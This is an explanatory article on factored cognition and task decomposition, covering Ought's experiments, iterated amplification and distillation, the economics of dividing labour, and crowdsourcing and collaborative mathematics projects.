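# Factored cognition and task decomposition experiments

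## The factored cognition hypothesis and how it can be tested

Factored cognition means solving a thinking task by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces that different agents handle. Each agent, which may be a person or a program such as a language model, sees little beyond its own piece. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made the idea its main project in 2018 and ran experiments on it with human participants. Researchers later applied it to language models for tasks such as summarising books and checking long texts.

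Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the web page that introduces the project, describes a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time for many questions, but probably not for one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 equally capable assistants, who each have 15 minutes of their own but are so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the group contains 10,101 people with about 2,500 hours of work between them. That is more than a full-time working year, though nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes. Ought wanted to know what such a group could do and which tasks, if any, it would be unable to do.

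The factored cognition hypothesis, in the loose form that Ought's researchers worked with, is that people can recursively split any cognitive task into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each of which one person can solve in ten minutes. A cognitive task is one whose product is information, such as a proof, a data analysis or a summary of a story. "Recursively" means that any subtask that is still too big is split again. "Interpretable" means that a person can understand both the subtask and its answer. The ten-minute limit is a convention, and Ought also worked with limits of 15 minutes and 90 seconds.

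Taken literally, the word "any" makes the hypothesis easy to refute, because one task that fails is enough. The weaker version of practical interest is that, on nearly all the tasks that matter, a large enough group of short-lived agents can match one person working for a long time.

Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement that subtasks be self-contained, meaning that someone can solve each one without knowing anything about the larger task. If the larger task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen the problem, and who may not even know that it concerns physics, must be able to solve the subtask. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, the engineers who design an electric car's battery know that they are working on a car and roughly what it has to do. When their instructions leave something out, they can fill the gap from that knowledge or ask someone. People in a strictly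 factored system can do neither, so whoever writes a subquestion has to include everything the answerer will need.

### A small example

Suppose the question is how many cells a frog has. The person who receives it decides to divide the volume of the frog's body by the volume of one cell, and asks for both figures. The two people who get those questions split them again. With round numbers, the result is the following *decomposition tree*, which has the main question at its root and the subquestions branching below it:

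- How many cells does a frog have? *About 10 billion.*
  - What is the volume of a typical adult frog? *30 cubic centimetres.*
    - How much does a typical adult frog weigh? *30 grams.*
    - What is the density of animal tissue? *About 1 gram per cubic centimetre.*
  - What is the volume of a typical animal cell? *About 3,000 cubic micrometres.*
    - How wide is a typical animal cell? *15 micrometres.*
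    - What is the volume of a cube with sides of 15 micrometres? *3,375 cubic micrometres.*

Seven people took part. The person who worked out the cube saw a line of geometry that did not mention cells or frogs. The person who gave the frog's weight did not know that anyone was counting cells. The person at the root saw the original question and two volumes, converted 30 cubic centimetres into 30 trillion cubic micrometres, and divided by 3,000.

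The tree also contains a mistake that none of its participants is well placed to notice. Amphibian cells tend to be larger than mammalian ones, and most people would take the volume of "a typical animal cell" from a mammal, which makes the count too high. A biologist who got the cell question might well have known this, but the question did not mention a frog. If the person at the root had asked for the volume of a typical frog cell, the question would have been just as self-contained and the answer would have been better.

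### Why alignment researchers took an interest

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A common way to train these systems is to have people judge their output, but this stops working when the output is too large or difficult for anyone to judge. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called tasks of this kind "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. If a system did such a task in small steps, and people could check every step, they might be able to supervise work that none of them could judge as a whole. Ought contrasted this approach with *end-to-end* training, in which people supervise the final result and prescribe no intermediate steps, in its 2022 tutorial chapter *Factored Cognition*, which shares its title with the earlier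 web page. But as the frog example shows, the final result can be wrong even when every step looks fine to the person who checks it.

In *factored generation*, agents divide the work of producing an answer, as they did with the frog. In *factored evaluation*, they divide the work of judging an answer that someone else has produced. Given the claim that a frog has ten billion cells, with the two volumes as support, one judge would check whether the total follows from the volumes and another would check whether the evidence supports the frog's volume. Neither would see the other's part. Ought (2020) tried factored evaluation with claims about film reviews. Evaluation is less restrictive than generation in one respect, because only the judges have to work with a narrow view, while the person who builds the argument may know the whole subject.

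The terms *amplification* and *distillation* come from a scheme for training AI systems on split-up work. In amplification, an overseer answers a question too hard for the model by splitting it and calling copies of the model on the parts. In distillation, the model trains on the answers from this slower process until it can produce them in a single call. The improved model then helps with the next, harder set of questions. The scheme includes distillation because trees of sub-questions grow so fast. In Ought's thought experiment, a third level of assistants would take the group from 10,101 people to more than a million.

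*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) describes the scheme for a series of tasks of increasing difficulty. The scheme works at every level only if people can split every task at one level into tasks from the level below, which the paper calls a strong assumption. This assumption is almost the same as the factored cognition hypothesis, and researchers can test it on people before they train any model.

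### What makes an experiment informative

Many projects split up work and succeed without testing the hypothesis. A test needs a *context limit*, a cap on what one agent may read, write or spend time on, and the software has to enforce it. Asking participants to ignore what they know about the whole task is not enough, because people who have glimpsed the whole task will use what they saw without meaning to.

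Ought (2018) first limited participants' time, generally to 90 seconds per visit to a subquestion. This forced people to split the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought then came to favour limiting how many characters an agent may read and write, for instance to 400, or roughly 70 words. At an ordinary pace, a person can read some 350 words in 90 seconds, so a time limit alone lets a participant read a whole short passage. It also penalises slow typists, although typing speed has no bearing on the hypothesis. A character limit controls what passes between agents, but it leaves each of them free to think about their 70 words for an hour, which is the kind of undivided work the experiment is meant to exclude. The safest design probably combines a tight text limit with a fairly generous time limit.

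The most useful baseline for the result is a single agent of the same kind who works on the whole task without restrictions, because the gap between that agent and the tree shows how much the context limit reduces performance. A lower baseline also helps. Ought had participants rate claims about films without any evidence, and they did no better than chance, so prior beliefs could not explain any later success.

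The tree and the baseline should also have the same budget, measured in hours of work for people or in computation for models. When a hundred people beat one, the extra labour may be the reason, and they might have done as well by *ensembling*, where each attempts the whole task and their answers are combined. Trees also have a *coordination overhead*, the extra time, text or computation needed to hand work over and combine it. Ought reported that this overhead was high. Reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours when split into pieces.

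How much this waste matters depends on what the splitting is for. Splitting can be very wasteful and still produce useful training data because, as Christiano and colleagues argued, the model can learn from the group even if the group does only slightly better than a single copy of the model. The amount of computation matters more if the whole tree has to run for every question.

Experiments also need to vary the depth of delegation, because the hypothesis is recursive and a single round doesn't test the recursion. Errors may accumulate as answers pass through more levels, or a deeper tree may accommodate evidence that doesn't fit in a shallow one. Researchers can tell which happens only by running the same tasks at several depths under the same context limit. Ought compared trees of depth 0, 1 and 2 but could not determine from its data whether depth 2 improved on depth 1.

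The tasks should be too hard for one agent to do under the limit, since otherwise the agent at the root can simply answer. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, met this condition by choosing arithmetic problems that the language model GPT-3 could not solve undivided. With human participants, hard tasks soon take too many hours. Ought therefore introduced *oracles*, participants with full background information and no limits. Oracles answer the subquestions that would give the least evidence about whether splitting works, and leave the rest to the other participants. This saves hours, but it puts an unrestricted agent inside the tree, and the experimenters have to guess correctly which subquestions are the easy ones.

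Experimenters also need to choose their settings before they see the results, including the size of the limits, the number of agents per piece and the rule for combining several answers into one. These choices can influence the results more than the effect under study does. In Ought's film experiment, 90 percent of accepted claims were true under one version of the combining rule, compared with 60 percent under two others. The researchers acknowledged that they had fitted the rule to the data afterwards.

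### Failed trials and easy successes

The hypothesis is that a workable way to split the task exists. A failed trial shows only that the participants did not find one in the time they had, not that none exists. Splitting tasks is an unusual skill. Evans and colleagues thought that people's usual ways of solving problems were unlikely to yield the most useful splits, and that researchers would therefore have to find out which splits help and then train people to produce them.

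Ought saw the effect of inexperience when it had strangers work on mathematical programming puzzles in ten-minute turns. Participants typically needed several attempts to learn to leave the next person in a better position instead of pushing ahead on their own. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so splitting up the work might not have caused a failure. The experiments were also small. Ought's seven online sessions with question trees in late 2018 used about 50 hours of participants' time, compared with 2,500 hours for the two-level group in the thought experiment.

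This defence can excuse too much, since an advocate can answer every failure by calling for more practice. The best protection is comparison with the unrestricted baseline. If people who can solve a task alone still fail at it in pieces, despite training and many times the hours, and they have stopped improving, the hypothesis would be in serious doubt for that kind of task.

Success on easy tasks also proves little, because agents who pass questions and answers to one another can carry out any computation that has a known procedure, such as long multiplication. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, confirmed this in 2018 with a program that records and reuses the steps a person takes. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, after which the program could evaluate any other expression without help.

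It is much less clear whether agents with ten minutes each can devise a procedure when nobody already has one. A student who reaches an exercise midway through a mathematics textbook draws on what they learned from weeks of earlier exercises, and a group of newcomers would have to rebuild all of that knowledge in writing. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on problems whose splitting rules they had coded themselves, and they stated that their results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

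## How people divide hard work: firms, science and crowdsourcing

Firms, scientists and online labour markets were dividing up real-world tasks long before Ought began its experiments. Hardly any of them limited what a participant could know, so their experience is not a test of factored cognition, but it helps show which tasks are easy to divide and how much work it takes to recombine the parts.

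### Where to cut

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that most complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, with strong links within their parts and weak links between them. His example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost regardless of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

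Like the reading from that thermometer, an answer passed up a decomposition tree is enough if the level above needs nothing else. In the frog example, the person at the root received a cell volume but did not learn that it came from a mammal, the one detail that mattered elsewhere in the tree. *The architecture of complexity*, a later commentary on Simon's essay of the same name, points out that real systems contain such cross-cutting connections. Simon hoped that they would matter less than the connections that fit the hierarchy, but that has to be checked for each task.

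Simon also gave an argument for small units that applies to people with ten-minute limits. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus adds one part at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies. Suppose the phone interrupts each step with probability *p* = 0.01. To get *k* steps in a row without an interruption, a watchmaker needs on average ((1 − *p*)^−*k* − 1)/*p* steps. That comes to about 10.6 steps for one of Hora's units and 1,170 for his whole watch. Tempus needs 2.3 million, so Hora is about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's estimate was 4,000, and course questions from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing the error.

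The parable seems to favour factored cognition when the parts are known, because a context limit interrupts everyone constantly. Hora already knows which ten parts hold together, but someone facing an unfamiliar problem doesn't, and needs some sign that a partial result is sound before building on it. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts.

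Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how programmers should divide software into modules. His example is a program that takes lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would follow the flowchart and write one module each for reading, rotating, sorting and printing. Nearly everyone on the project then has to know how the program stores its lines in memory, and changing the storage format means changing every module.

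In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, one module stores the lines. Other modules can call it to get the third character of the second word, but they contain no information about where that character is in memory, so a new storage format affects only the storage module. Both versions work, and Parnas noted that they could even produce identical running code. They differ in how much the people writing one part have to know about the others, a concern close to the requirement that subtasks be self-contained.

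If Parnas was right, the order in which one person would do a task is a poor guide to how several people should share it. His evidence was a small program and some experience from class projects, and he gave no measurements of how much time either split saved. He also warned that the second version would run slowly if every request between modules went through an elaborate calling procedure, which is a software form of coordination overhead.

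### What coordination costs

When people divide work, the overhead can use up all the time that splitting saves. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued against measuring software projects in "man-months", as if ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten. That exchange works for reaping wheat, because the reapers don't need to talk to each other, but not for bearing a child, which takes nine months and can't be divided. Most software lies in between, because people can share the work but have to communicate to do it.

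Brooks divided the burden of communication into training and coordination. Each new worker needs training in the technology, the goals and the plan, so the training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. If every part of the work also needs separate coordination with every other part, the coordination effort grows with the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A team of 5 has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225, so ten times as many people have more than 120 times as many pairs. If each pair has to talk for one hour a week, everyone spends four hours a week talking in the small team and 49 in the large one, which is more than a normal working week.

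A decomposition tree avoids this growth by limiting who talks to whom. Each person except the one at the top is linked to whoever asked them their question, so fifty people have only 49 links. The 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment have 10,100 links, compared with about 51 million possible pairs. Context limits also remove most of the training Brooks describes, since nobody learns the overall plan. This works if the subtasks are independent. Otherwise, the missing conversations lead to mistakes, or to long questions written to cover everything the answerer might need.

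Economists have treated the same trade-off as a question about team size. Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limited how far people could specialise. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of combining specialists is more often the limit. In their model, output per member is *B*(*H*, *n*), where *n* is team size and *H* is the general knowledge available. Output per member rises with *n* because each person practises a narrower set of tasks. Coordination cost per member, *C*(*n*), also rises, through shirking, misunderstandings and breakdowns between members. A team is the best size when the gain from making it slightly larger equals the extra coordination cost.

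Suppose, with invented numbers, that output per member is 10√*n* and the cost per member is *n*. A person working alone nets 9, each member of a team of 25 nets 25, and each member of a team of 100 nets nothing. Becker and Murphy's real examples include paediatricians and historians. Most paediatricians treat childhood illness in general, because parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists. A historian who covered only a few years would know them better, but would constantly have to consult the historians of neighbouring years.

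In Becker and Murphy's model, workers start out identical, and dividing labour helps because they invest time in their own specialities. A factored cognition participant who works for ten minutes and then leaves can't make that investment. Factored cognition therefore gives up the usual benefit of dividing labour while still needing much of the coordination. In return, the work can be checked piece by piece and shared among thousands of short-lived agents.

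### Mathematics with strangers

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that a large number of people might solve a research problem together by posting short comments. He hoped they could do so without any one participant having to think especially hard, an idea close to the factored cognition hypothesis. Participants in the first Polymath Project looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Loosely, according to the theorem, marking a fixed fraction of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board always produces a complete line if the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

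After 37 days he announced that the participants had probably succeeded. By his and Michael Nielsen's count in *Nature*, 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments totalling 170,000 words, which would take around 12 hours to read. Participants could read everything and think about the problem for as long as they liked. The project therefore kept individual contributions small but didn't limit anyone's context. Its success shows that experts can advance a proof in small public steps, but not that they could do so without following the whole argument.

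A later Polymath project was divided much more cleanly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than 70 million, and a group organised by Terence Tao set out to lower that figure. Zhang's proof had three main stages. The first measures how evenly the primes spread through certain sequences, the second uses that measurement to work out how many entries a pattern of integers must have, and the third finds the narrowest suitable pattern of that size. Each stage passes little more than a number to the next, so people could improve one without mastering the others, and any gain improved the final bound. The group lowered the bound to 4,680, and then to 246 with the help of a new method from James Maynard. The work was nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but the division came from Zhang's proof, which he had found alone after years of work.

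Team size also seems to affect the kind of science that people produce. In a 2019 *Nature* paper, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans scored more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 for disruption. To score a paper, they took the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, subtracted the number that cite both, and divided the result by the number that cite either. A score near 1 means that later authors treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treated it as a continuation of earlier work. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

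Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern, and it largely persisted when the same people moved between teams of different sizes, which makes it harder to attribute to who joins large teams. However, the data are observational, and the score tends to be lower for papers with long reference lists, because later papers that cite them are more likely to cite some of the same work. The study gives some reason to expect that divided work will be better at extending a known approach than at finding a new one. It provides no direct evidence about agents with limited context, since team members could talk as much as they wanted.

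Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, came closer to self-contained subtasks. It studied the laws that a single operation on pairs of objects can obey, such as the commutative law, *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project aimed to determine whether each law implies each of the others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. A contributor can settle one with a proof or a counterexample without knowing anything about the others.

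Contributors wrote their results in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a formal proof. In an ordinary collaboration, someone has to read a stranger's argument or decide to trust it, which limits how many strangers can join. With Lean checking the proofs, the project could accept a valid one from an unknown amateur or an automated search as readily as from a professor. Like the clicks in Simon's safe, these checks let people confirm that one piece was right before they had the rest. Automated methods settled the great majority of the questions early on. People then spent months on the harder ones that remained, and by spring 2025 they had settled every question in Lean.

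Two features made this an easy case for splitting. The definition of the problem supplied the list of questions, so nobody had to devise a decomposition. When a question turned out to be hard, contributors didn't have to split it further and could work on it for weeks, discussing it openly with everyone else.

### Crowds with small paid tasks

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, gave researchers a more controlled setting. The workers were strangers and usually stayed for a few minutes. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built *Soylent*, a word-processor add-on that sent passages to these workers for shortening, proofreading or other edits. The project involved 8,809 workers and 2,256 tasks, and the researchers found that roughly 30 percent of the results from open-ended tasks were poor.

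The bad results came from workers doing too little or too much. Some did only enough to get paid, such as one who corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of errors. Another worker, asked to reword a phrase, supplied ten synonyms in a row and left the sentence ungrammatical. Workers also introduced new errors, and one edit wrongly described the novel *Of Mice and Men* as a film.

Bernstein and colleagues responded with a pattern they called Find-Fix-Verify. In the Find stage, several workers independently mark places that need attention, and the software keeps those that enough workers marked. In the Fix stage, other workers propose changes to one marked place at a time. In the Verify stage, another group votes out the bad proposals. Separating Find from Fix stops lazy workers from all choosing the easiest correction and eager ones from rewriting everything.

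*Reflection on "Soylent"*, a course note from Virginia Tech, summarises the results. The shortening tool cut texts to between 78 and 90 percent of their original length, the proofreading tool caught 67 percent of errors, and workers understood 88 percent of custom requests. These figures are respectable for workers with a 30 percent failure rate, but they are better evidence that quality control works than that people can work with narrow context, because workers in the Fix stage could read the paragraph around the marked text even though they could edit only the marked text.

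In 2010, Greg Little and colleagues used TurKit, their programming toolkit, to compare two ways of using several workers on one task. In the parallel version, each person started from scratch and voters picked the best result, while in the iterative version, each person saw and improved on earlier work. The tasks were describing images, brainstorming company names and transcribing blurred text. Image descriptions scored 7.9 out of ten with iteration and 7.4 in parallel. Iteration also raised the average quality of the names, but the best names tended to come from people who had not seen anyone else's. In the transcription task, a bad early guess sometimes misled everyone who came later.

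The best design therefore depends on whether the user wants a good average or one excellent answer, and on how easily people can recognise a wrong turn. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers, applies the same choice to systems that link several language model calls. But neither version of the TurKit experiment divided the task. Each worker had the full context, describing the whole image or trying to read the whole passage, so the experiment compared ensembling with revision.

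CrowdForge, which Aniket Kittur and colleagues presented in 2011, did split the product. It borrowed its structure from MapReduce, a method for spreading a computation over many machines. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline in the *partition* step. In the *map* step, many workers each contributed a fact for one heading, and in the *reduce* step others turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. An article took about 36 small tasks and cost a little over three dollars. The researchers also paid individual workers about the same amount to write an article alone. On average, raters preferred the group's articles to the individuals' and rated them about as good as the Simple English Wikipedia article.

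This is one of the few crowdsourcing comparisons that use an individual with the same budget as the baseline, and the split version did better. But the task suited splitting, because a paragraph on the city's history and one on its museums hardly depend on each other, and people already know what headings to expect in an encyclopedia article. The researchers had also chosen the three steps, so workers filled in the outline without having to work out that they should start with one.

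Turkomatic let crowd workers decide whether and how to split a task. Anand Kulkarni and colleagues showed each worker a task and a fixed payment, and asked whether the payment was enough for the work. If it wasn't, the worker split the task into smaller ones, and the software put each one through the same procedure. When the tasks were small enough, workers solved them and others merged the results. Of these systems, Turkomatic was the closest to the recursive procedure in Ought's thought experiment.

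*Crowdsourcing Workflows*, a set of online study notes on the research from 1cademy, reports that unsupervised crowd workers often had trouble planning. Results improved when workers were more knowledgeable and when the requester could review and edit the plan as it developed. Without the requester's input, workers had to make plans or produce content with a limited grasp of what the requester wanted. Some joined a workflow that had already gone off course and tried to repair it, and a few emailed the researchers to suggest improvements, according to the notes.

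Those emails show a weakness of strict factoring: the workers could see that something was wrong but had no way within the system to tell the people above them. The failures themselves are weaker evidence against factoring, because planning, the hardest job in the system, fell to untrained people earning small sums. The intervention that fixed the problem also brought in someone who knew the whole task.

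### Plans that could not change

By the mid-2010s some crowdsourcing researchers had concluded that small tasks done by anonymous workers would never produce a design or a piece of software. Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, replaced the anonymous workers with paid experts such as designers and programmers. A flash team follows a sequence of tasks with defined handoffs between them. Software hires people as the project needs them, and it can start a stage as soon as the previous one has produced usable preliminary results. Retelny and colleagues reported that flash teams finished projects in half the work time of teams that managed themselves.

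Experts bring back the specialised skill that Becker and Murphy's model depends on, and they cope better with incomplete handoffs. They also benefit from knowing each other. In a field experiment with crowd workers by Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016), teams whose members had worked together before performed about twice as well as teams of strangers. A strict context limit removes this shared history, which gives workers context that isn't written in the instructions.

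But a flash team still worked to a plan. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) asked whether any fixed plan could be adequate for complex work. They followed 22 workers in six crowd teams, each with a workflow for building a web application. They analysed activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself to find out how people used the workflows and departed from them.

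The workflows helped people know what to do next and who was responsible for what. In many cases, though, they also kept workers from changing the plan when the work required it. For example, a programmer might discover that a page can't work as the designer drew it. In an ordinary office, the two would talk and probably revise the design. In a fixed workflow, the design stage is over, the designer may have left, and the programmer still has instructions to build the page as drawn. The programmer can follow the instructions, knowing the result will be bad, or quietly work around them.

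Retelny and colleagues concluded that people learn what a complex goal involves partly by working on it, so they have to revise their plans along the way. A conventional workflow fixes the tasks, their order and their handoffs before anyone has learned this. In the researchers' view, better workflow design won't solve the problem, because designers would need that knowledge in advance.

*The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003) describes in economic terms how organisations can coordinate beforehand, through rules and task guidelines, or afterwards, through communication and broader jobs. Workflows rely almost entirely on the first method. The Stanford group's next system, described in *Flash Organizations*, added much more of the second. Workers filled roles in a hierarchy, as members of a film crew do, and could propose changes to the tasks and the structure during the project.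 The procedure resembled the one programmers use to suggest, review and merge changes to shared code. These organisations completed projects in product design, software development and game production. 1cademy's *Implications for Future Design (How Crowdsourcing Workflows Constrain Complex Work)* describes the researchers' aim as a balance between structure and flexibility.

Case studies of six teams building web applications can't show that no workflow will ever be enough, and they had no comparison group that did the same projects without a workflow. The criticism also applies only partly to factored cognition. In a decomposition tree, the person who asks a subquestion can read the answer before deciding what to ask next, so the plan can change during the work. But the programmer and the designer can't talk to each other if they are on different branches. The programmer can report the problem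 only in an answer, and someone higher up has to recognise that it matters to the designer.

### The untested combination

The successful projects had two advantages that a strict test would remove. First, someone who could see the whole task usually decided how to divide it. Bernstein's group designed Find-Fix-Verify, Kittur's group chose partition, map and reduce, and Zhang's proof supplied the stages for the prime-gap project. Second, participants generally knew, or could find out, what they were working towards. A CrowdForge worker who contributed a fact knew it was for an article about New York, and so could choose a suitable one without detailed instructions.

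Turkomatic removed the first advantage and part of the second, and its unsupervised workers struggled. But it did not enforce a reading limit, so its results can't separate the effect of narrow context from that of poor planning by untrained people. None of these projects ran the same task at several depths under one reading limit. These projects therefore don't show whether trained participants, each seeing only a small piece, can find a good way to split a task that nobody has split before.

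## Training a network on decompositions, from 2018

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from amplification at all, using task decompositions they already knew. In amplification, the model helps produce the answers it later trains on, so its early mistakes might keep coming back as training data. The researchers chose five mathematical tasks with known solutions, which let them measure the network's accuracy without training it on those solutions.

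### The training loop

Training repeats these steps many times:

1. The software samples a question.
2. An overseer asks a subquestion that would help, and the current model answers it.
3. The overseer reads that answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
4. The overseer combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
5. The model trains to give this final answer directly when it sees the original question.

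The overseer was a program that the researchers had written. In real use it would be a person with limited time, so the researchers called the program as rarely as they could. They trained a second network to imitate it by predicting its next subquestion and how it would turn the subanswers into an answer. This imitator then replaced the program in producing the model's training data. The program still had to handle some questions throughout training, because the model's subanswers kept changing and the imitator had to learn to respond to the new ones.

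Neither the program nor the imitator saw the whole problem. The program could look up single facts about it, and those lookups were always correct, but the model read all the facts before answering. The experiment therefore limited the context of the agent that split the questions but not of the agents that answered the parts.

### A worked example

One of the tasks was to apply a permutation many times. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, with no two items going to the same place. For example, suppose eight lockers each contain a note with the number of another locker. Locker 1 points to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1, while lockers 4, 6 and 8 form a second loop. The task is then to work out where someone ends up if they start at locker 1 and follow eight notes.

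The overseer's rule is to halve the number of notes. Writing σ for the permutation and σᵏ for following *k* notes, the rule for even numbers is σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). For odd numbers, it adds one lookup at the end, giving σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))). To find where eight notes lead from locker 1, the overseer asks the model where four notes lead from locker 1 and gets 7, then asks where four notes lead from locker 7 and gets 2. The model then trains on locker 2 as the answer to the original question.

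That result is reliable only if the model can already follow four notes, which it learns from answers to questions about two. The overseer can answer questions about two or three notes without the model by looking up each note itself. At the start, when the model guesses at random, only these short questions have reliable answers to train on. Once the model has learned them, the answers for four to seven notes become reliable, then those for eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. This progression doesn't have to be scheduled, because although questions of every length are in the data from the beginning, the training answers for the long ones are mostly wrong until the model has mastered the shorter ones.

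Small errors at the lowest level compound at higher levels. Suppose the model is right 99 percent of the time on two notes, its errors are independent, and it learns each later level exactly as well as its training answers allow. Each doubling of the number of notes then squares the accuracy, which falls to about 85 percent by 32 notes. In the experiment, accuracy on two and three notes quickly came close to 100 percent.

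The researchers also increased the size of the problems during training, from 8 items to 64, moving to larger ones whenever the model matched at least 85 percent of the answers in its training data. A network trained on the true answers also needed this gradual increase to learn in a reasonable time, so the need for it did not come from amplification.

A model trained only on questions about eight notes would never learn to follow four notes, so the researchers chose a mix of training questions that included every subquestion reasonably often. They could do this because they knew the rule for splitting questions. But for a question about economic policy, someone would have to work out which subquestions would come up.

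### Results and costs

The network learned all five tasks, almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a graph and finding the value of a variable from a long list of definitions. Amplification needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate the answers as well as learn from them. Each answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and the imitator. This takes little computation compared with running a whole tree, because the system split each question only once and took the subanswers directly from the model.

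Amplification needed far less outside supervision than ordinary supervised learning. The researchers called the overseer program 7,000 times for the permutation task and between 6,000 and 24,000 times for the others, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. At one item a minute, a person would take about 117 hours to supply 7,000 items and 19 years without a break to supply ten million. But a network can learn to imitate the permutation rule from few examples because the rule fits on two lines. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples, and perhaps a good language model as the imitator.

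The finished network answers in one step and may not follow the overseer's method at all. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it is a drawback for anyone who wants to supervise a system by checking its steps. They can inspect the steps that produced the training answers, but the network's own answers come without any.

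### What the tasks left untested

The five tasks used symbols instead of natural language. Each question was a short string from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols, so the model could not misread a subquestion, and the overseer could not leave out information the answerer needed.

For some tasks, writing the splitting rule took ingenuity. In the shortest-route task, the overseer queries the model for the first step from one point to another, gets an alternative by querying again or picking a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. This procedure improves a guess instead of dividing the question, and it works only because the overseer can compare two candidates. A person given only the question might well not have devised it.

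Christiano and colleagues gave an example and an argument for real tasks but did not run a test. In their example, a person could compare two designs for a city's public transport by having copies of a model separately assess usefulness, cost and risks, then weighing the results. They argued that the copies should be easier to coordinate than people because the copies have no conflicting interests and can work one after another.

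### Ought's trials with GPT-2

In 2019, Ought tried to train a language model to split questions written in English. It used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, and began with Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that each take several facts to answer. One example is which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. GPT-2 split each question, Google searches supplied the subanswers, and the system combined them. The system answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. Ought reported no score for searching with the whole question, so it is hard to know how much the splitting contributed.

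Ought also collected estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, along with the steps people used to split them. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. This is a harsh measure, because a different split may work just as well. One question was how many cells are in a frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis*. The recorded split divides the frog's volume by the volume of a cell from the same species, which avoids the mistake in the earlier frog example.

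GPT-2 could learn from these demonstrations only after Ought put them into a rigid format, with a formal version of the question, two subquestions and an instruction such as "A1 / A2". To choose the format, Ought estimated how many times more data it would take to halve the model's prediction error. Ought described the results as weak initial evidence that training language models on decompositions might work. The trials covered only the imitator's half of the 2018 scheme, since no model was trained on the combined answers.

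### When the gain survives distillation

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested distillation with a much larger language model, Llama-2-70B-chat. They ran it through several slow procedures, kept only the final answers, and trained the same model to produce those answers directly. They had no correct answers to train on, so they filtered for consistency, for example by running a procedure several times and discarding questions without a majority answer.

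| Task | Slow procedure | Direct answer | Slow procedure's score | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two responses is better | Score each criterion separately, then average | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question first | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | Rephrase the question first | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
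| Trivia with a misleading hint | Rewrite the question without the hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| School-level maths problems (GSM8k) | Reason step by step | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The judging task is the only one of the five that used factored evaluation. The model listed criteria for a good response, scored both responses on each criterion in a separate call, and averaged the scores. This took about 2,118 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per comparison, while the distilled model needed 4 and agreed with human judges more often. On MT-bench, a set of questions from another source, the distilled model agreed with human judges 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the multi-call procedure.

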